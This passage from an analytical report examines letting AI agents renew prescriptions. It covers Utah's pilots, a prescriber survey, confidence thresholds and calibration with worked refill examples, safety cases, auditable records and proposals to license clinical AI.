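| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Easy for some drugs, impossible after a major bleed | Company's doctors; pharmacist | Company is insured, but courts have not tested its duties | Patient, $4 |
| Nolla Health | Eight acne treatments | Usually possible by stopping the cream | Company's doctors | Company must be insured, also untested | Patient, about $5 a month plus medicine |

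Doctronic has the widest scope of the systems in this table. The others each deal with one condition, one drug or a handful of creams, so their makers could study the likely mistakes one by one. Doctronic covers 190 drugs for dozens of conditions, so far more can go wrong, and it depends on what patients remember. The AI office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would be more harmful or harder to undo. By that rule, Utah should have started with acne cream and left blood thinners until much later, but it did the reverse.

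In most of these cases, a company took the first risk. The eye-screening company accepted liability because it wanted clinics to buy its device. Doctronic and Nolla bought insurance because Utah would not let them start without protection against claims. The state risked its reputation and its relations with doctors, but little money. The daGOAT trial was the only case in which a hospital let an algorithm make decisions about its own patients, and its physicians could overrule those decisions.

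A start-up has more reason than a hospital to be the first to let software make decisions alone. If Doctronic's software works without a doctor, the company can sell it in other states, and if it fails, investors lose their money. A hospital that lets software handle its prescription refills saves some of its doctors' time, but if the software fails, the hospital has harmed its own patients and still has to treat them. The start-up and the hospital can therefore both judge the error rate correctly and still reach opposite decisions about using the software.

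Utah's experience also suggests that licensing law is not the only obstacle for hospitals. The state began suspending its rules in this field in October 2025. A start-up signed up immediately, while the two big health systems did so a year later and have yet to announce what they will delegate. The evidence is weak, since it comes from one state and hospitals may simply take longer to reach agreement.

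Hospitals may not be able to delay using agents for as long as they like. Patients deal with Doctronic directly, so even if a hospital requires a doctor's approval for every refill, its patients can have their drugs renewed by software that cannot see the hospital's records. An agent run by the hospital could at least check those records for test results such as potassium levels.

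## The conditions clinicians and hospitals set for delegation

A hospital that wanted to run its own renewal agent would first need the support of the clinicians whose patients the agent would serve. The most direct evidence on what clinicians would accept comes from LaRocco and colleagues' survey of 136 American prescribers. Three-quarters of the respondents were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Of all respondents, 86% already used AI in their jobs.

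### What prescribers would accept

The researchers sent the survey to email lists at several institutions, but most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. The researchers suspect that the answers lean negative because the subject is polarising.

Respondents were most willing to let AI agents prescribe without sign-off for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, but only 23.5% (32 people) were in favour. Support for the same refills fell to 14% if the patients had complex conditions. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, support was 5% or less, and more than 83% were opposed. Patients in the Wolters Kluwer survey were far more comfortable with AI agents prescribing without sign-off, although the two surveys worded their questions differently.

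LaRocco and colleagues then described an agent that escalates a case whenever its calibrated confidence falls below a set level. They asked respondents how much this feature affected their willingness to let AI prescribe. 67.4% chose the strongest of the four answers, that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without it.

The survey shows that most respondents considered escalation necessary, but not how many would accept an agent that had it. Someone who would never let an AI prescribe could also have given this answer, because no other option fitted that view. The researchers also asked about support before they asked about escalation, and did not repeat the support questions afterwards. The paper's statement that clinicians did not broadly endorse autonomous prescribing "even with calibration" therefore goes beyond what the survey measured.

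Respondents disagreed on who should set the level at which an agent escalates. Only 5.3% would leave it to the AI company, while 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups.

### Whom prescribers would hold responsible

LaRocco and colleagues also presented four cases in which an agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. Respondents used a 0-to-5 scale to rate the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient, who had consented to the agent's use.

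| Agent's confidence | What happened before the reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent prescribed without telling the clinician | Organisations rated more responsible than individuals |
| High | The agent prescribed without telling the clinician | The same, with the AI company 0.29 points higher than when confidence was low |
| Low | The agent escalated; the clinician agreed and recorded why | Organisations still rated higher, but by less |
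| High | The agent escalated; the clinician agreed and recorded why | Organisations rated higher, with the clinician 0.16 points lower than when confidence was low |

The finding that organisations bear more responsibility than individuals in all four cases is weaker than it looks, because the score for individuals averages the clinician with the patient, who received the lowest ratings throughout. That average would have been low even if the clinician had received the highest rating of all five parties. This may well have happened, since the caption to the paper's chart makes an exception for cases in which the agent escalated.

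The shifts of 0.29 and 0.16 points are small and come from exploratory comparisons, but they make sense. A company seems more at fault if its agent was confidently wrong, and a clinician who approves a prescription the agent had flagged as doubtful has knowingly taken a risk. Clinicians are not necessarily happy to take that risk, and one respondent wrote that if providers accept liability, "they should be compensated".

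### How a confidence threshold works

An agent that escalates according to its confidence works in three steps:

1. It prepares a proposal and estimates the probability that the proposal is right.
2. It compares this estimate with a threshold the hospital has set.
3. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise it escalates.

When clinicians don't sign off on each decision, the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right determines whether a clinician sees the case at all, so the estimate needs to be calibrated. A hospital can check this by running the agent on past requests. If the agent was about 90% confident on 400 of them, it should have been right on about 360.

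An agent's confidence ratings must be calibrated, and they must also be lower for the requests it is more likely to get wrong. An agent that is right 93% of the time and reports 93% confidence on every request is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help in choosing which requests to escalate.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic receives 1,000 refill requests, and its agent would handle 930 of them correctly. A calibrated version of the agent accurately estimates how likely it is to be right about each group of requests. An overconfident version makes the same proposals but overestimates its chance of being right on half of them.

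| Requests | Wrong proposals | Calibrated agent's confidence | Overconfident agent's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 99% | 99% |
| 300 | 15 | 95% | 99% |
| 150 | 30 | 80% | 95% |
| 50 | 20 | 60% | 80% |

The clinic is choosing between thresholds of 98% and 90%. Each escalated request takes a doctor four minutes, so handling all 1,000 without an agent would take almost 67 hours.

| Agent and threshold | Handled alone | Errors let through | Escalated | Doctor's time |
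|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 98% | 500 | 5 | 500 | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Calibrated, 90% | 800 | 20 | 200 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Overconfident, 98% | 800 | 20 | 200 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Overconfident, 90% | 950 | 50 | 50 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

With the calibrated agent, lowering the threshold saves 20 hours of a doctor's time but lets through 15 more errors, which is 80 minutes saved for each extra error. That might be acceptable for hay fever tablets but not for blood thinners.

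At the 98% threshold, the overconfident agent lets through four times as many errors as the calibrated one. A manager could easily miss this, because the overconfident agent escalates fewer requests and saves more time, so it seems to be doing better. The manager would expect about eight errors among 800 requests rated at 99%, but there would be 20.

Checking the agent against past requests would show that it is right on 97.5% of the requests it rates at 99%. But the clinic still could not reduce the errors to five without escalating every request, because the agent gives the same rating to the 500 safest requests and the 300 riskier ones.

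Real models differ by at least this much. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 models that choose from fixed options and give a probability for each. On 1,273 medical exam questions, the error rate among answers to which a model gave a probability of 90% or higher ranged from 1.71% to 12.77% across the models. With perfect calibration, it would be at most about 10%. A hospital that kept the same probability threshold but changed its model could therefore let through several times as many errors.

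Calibration seems to be improving. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 points for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though a human tester had the smallest gap.

### Hard, unfamiliar and incomplete cases

An agent's recommendation may be uncertain because a case is hard or because it is unfamiliar. In a hard case, several drugs are defensible and the evidence does not clearly favour any of them, so more training data would not settle the choice. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises in unfamiliar cases, where the agent was trained on few similar patients, such as people with a rare kidney disorder, though a specialist might find the choice easy.

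The agent's analysis is useful in a hard case because it can set out the competing drugs and the evidence for each. In an unfamiliar case, the agent has little basis for any recommendation, and automation bias could lead the doctor to follow a bad one. LaRocco and colleagues therefore argue that in such cases the agent should show the doctor only the patient's clinical data.

Their respondents partly agreed. For the hard case, 71.0% wanted a summary of competing options and 15.3% wanted only clinical data. For the unfamiliar case, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted only the data. Almost 60% thought the two cases called for fundamentally different approaches, but 22.7% would review both the same way.

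Showing clinicians less AI output also carries a risk. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI estimated the likelihood of three possible causes, but in some cases the system withheld misleading estimates and displayed a message deferring to the clinician. For causes whose estimates were withheld, clinicians missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% when they had no AI. They may have assumed that the AI had found nothing.

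The AI in this experiment still showed its other estimates, so the effect might be smaller when an AI hands over a whole case. The increase was also much smaller among clinicians who had used decision support before, although that comparison was exploratory. Even so, a hospital should not assume that doctors treat escalated cases as they would have without the agent.

A case can also lack necessary information. If the lisinopril patient has no recent potassium result, the agent should ask for one, because neither a drug list nor an expert can supply it. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether three models could tell when to ask for more information. They showed the models between a quarter and all of the evidence in 50 synthetic cases, and let them diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 resulting situations, the models did not all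 choose the same action. Even when it had all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 asked for more in half the cases.

Some models answer even when they should abstain. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from 500 medical exam questions and added the option "insufficient information". Some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. Most of the models were old or small, and GPT-5, the newest, was fairly well calibrated on the unaltered questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that giving models an explicit option to abstain made them safer, while using a larger model made little difference. Hospitals can add such an option cheaply.

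### Written limits for each task

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes giving software an "automation scope of practice", equivalent to hospital privileges, that sets limits for each task.

| Authority | Example tasks | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Never delegated | Final diagnosis, treatment selection, chemotherapy dosing | Makes the decision |
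| Supervised analysis | Suggesting diagnoses, flagging drug interactions | Accepts, changes or rejects the output |
| Assistance | Drafting notes, summarising test results | Checks the output for mistakes and omissions |
| Conditional delegation | Scheduling follow-up, monitoring reminders, triage of stable outpatient referrals | Handles exceptions, while the hospital audits the rest |

Under this scheme, hospitals would apply stricter limits if a patient was unstable, data were missing or an error would be hard to reverse. The scheme would rule out Utah's acne service, which selects a treatment by itself. Its examples do not include refills, and hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether renewing lisinopril counts as following a protocol or selecting a treatment. Pan and colleagues base their proposal on a reading of earlier research, not on a trial.

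A written scope for the lisinopril agent might keep the clinic's limits on blood pressure and potassium, and add that the potassium result must be from the past month. It would forbid dose changes and require escalation if the patient is pregnant. It should also state when the agent loses its authority, for example if the connection to the laboratory has been down for a day.

Liu and Liu propose that hospitals withhold, downgrade or suspend an agent's actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. In their work on recoverability, they also propose reducing an agent's authority as the chance of correcting an error shrinks, while keeping monitoring and unfinished tasks going. If a hospital instead switched off an agent that had postponed a warfarin patient's blood test, staff might forget to book another.

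Simple versions of automatic suspension already exist. Some insulin pumps linked to a glucose sensor suspend delivery when glucose is below a set limit or predicted to fall below it. Utah's newer pilots return to full physician review after a severe adverse event. Reducing an agent's authority patient by patient is still a proposal.

### Safety cases

A scope of practice states what an agent may do, and a safety case explains why the hospital believes the agent can do it safely. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) describes a safety case as a set of safety claims, each linked to evidence. For the refill agent, one claim might be that it never renews lisinopril without a recent potassium result. The evidence could be a test on 5,000 past requests, including some with results in scanned documents. Liu and Liu would also want the hospital to list the remaining risks.

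In its healthcare example, *AGENTSAFE* claims that the agent cannot prescribe without a clinician's approval. For A3, a hospital would need the claim that the agent prescribes safely without approval, which is much harder to demonstrate.

Developers have tried parts of this approach. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes clinical safety cases that include evidence about how an AI reaches its outputs, and ACR Assess-AI, which monitors imaging AI across several healthcare facilities after installation. The closest match to what LaRocco and colleagues want is SMIRK, a car-industry system that combines a safety case with a monitor that detects unfamiliar situations. None of these examples shows that a safety case has made it safe for an agent to prescribe alone.

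### Records that an investigator can rerun

Most language-model agents leave a transcript of what they did, but their written explanations may omit the findings that led to a decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Decision2Care, a system that records the probability of every option at each step. An investigator can remove a test result, rerun the case and see whether the decision changes.

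The researchers tested the system on the records of 546 past emergency admissions. With its threshold set to keep about half the cases, it kept 269 and diagnosed 265 of them (98.5%) correctly. It sent the other 277 for review, including 67 of the 71 it had misdiagnosed. About one in four of the diagnoses sent for review was therefore wrong, so a reviewer would have much more reason to stay alert than if nearly every diagnosis were right.

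The researchers traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report. When they removed the report, the system reached the right diagnosis in three of the four cases. Withholding the patients' histories cut overall accuracy from 86.5% to 59.4%, but the system then kept 35% of cases instead of 50%, and 97.5% of those diagnoses were still right. False information was more dangerous. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal ones, the system kept only about 4% of cases but got roughly one in six of them wrong.

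No patient's care depended on these decisions, and the system chose from fixed lists. Still, a record of this kind would help investigators after a patient was injured. In the diltiazem case, they could add the missing heart diagnosis and rerun the request. If the agent then escalated it, the fault would lie in the hospital's records. If it still renewed the drug, the agent would be unsafe for patients with that diagnosis.

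### Licensing AI like a clinician

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing clinical AI much as states license people. According to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the AI would first pass tests of defined skills and then work under supervision in approved health systems. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would grant it local privileges and could withdraw them.

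The proposal would give an agent the licence and privileges it now lacks. It would also make clinicians and institutions liable for restricted licences and riskier functions, and developers liable for tasks the AI performs with more autonomy. This would address the complaint of prescribers who expect to be blamed for decisions they never saw.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Bergman explains that an AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate in the US medical licensing exams. That is a low bar for current models, which can do very well in exams and still fail when working in a patient record. The AI would then work under supervision, which would be a much better test. The licence would last a year or two. In Bergman's example of a rural clinic,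 the AI still could not prescribe without a clinician.

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call Bressman's proposal a "clever thought experiment". They welcome its flexibility but doubt it would remove the need for central regulation. They also consider liability unresolved and are unsure whether boards could acquire the necessary expertise.

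Nobody has tried the full scheme, and there is no federal licensing body for AI. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that state lawmakers advanced a licensing bill in March, and Utah's staged review resembles the supervised period.

### How much autonomy is left

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that an agent meeting their conditions would lack much of what "autonomy" usually means. In their view, an agent that stops when it is unsure and shows its reasoning is more like closely supervised decision support than an independent prescriber.

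The refill example suggests that this is only partly right. At the 98% threshold, the calibrated agent renews 500 prescriptions that no clinician has seen. For those patients it works at A3, just as it would without any conditions, and for the other 500 it makes no decision. The conditions reduce the number of cases the agent decides, but not its authority over those cases.

The conclusion becomes more accurate as the limits tighten. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 requests are for low-risk drugs and uncomplicated patients, the only category with appreciable support among prescribers, and the agent's confidence is high enough for it to handle 300 of them. That saves 20 hours. If the clinic then spends ten minutes auditing each of 30 renewals, the net saving falls to 15 of the original 67 hours. A small clinic might not think this modest gain worth the trouble of writing a safety case.

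The survey also cannot show that these conditions are the minimum needed for safety, since it records only what clinicians want. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that doctors use drugs whose mechanisms they do not fully understand, and that narrow limits might keep an agent safe without confidence estimates. But they argue that a system with authority to prescribe still needs some signal of uncertainty for each decision. This argument is more convincing for an agent that covers 190 drugs than for one that renews a single drug under strict rules, because a rule that escalates every potassium result of 5.5 or above works without a confidence estimate.

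Supporters of delegation reply that even limited autonomy saves work. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* proposes that AI should act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians with the rest, which could reduce the time they spend on review. Bergman argues that only AI working with little or no supervision can really expand capacity, because the supply of clinicians limits what any other AI can do. He overstates this, since an assistant that saves doctors time also lets them see more patients, but he is right that requiring clinicians to sign off limits the savings.

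The limits can also widen as evidence accumulates, and escalated cases are a good source of evidence. The clinic could record what the agent would have done in each case, hide this from the doctor and compare the two decisions afterwards. If the agent and the doctors agreed on nearly all of the 300 requests rated at 95%, and a second doctor found no serious errors where they differed, the clinic would have a reason to lower the threshold for those drugs. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changed the model, because a rating of 95% might no longer mean the same thing.
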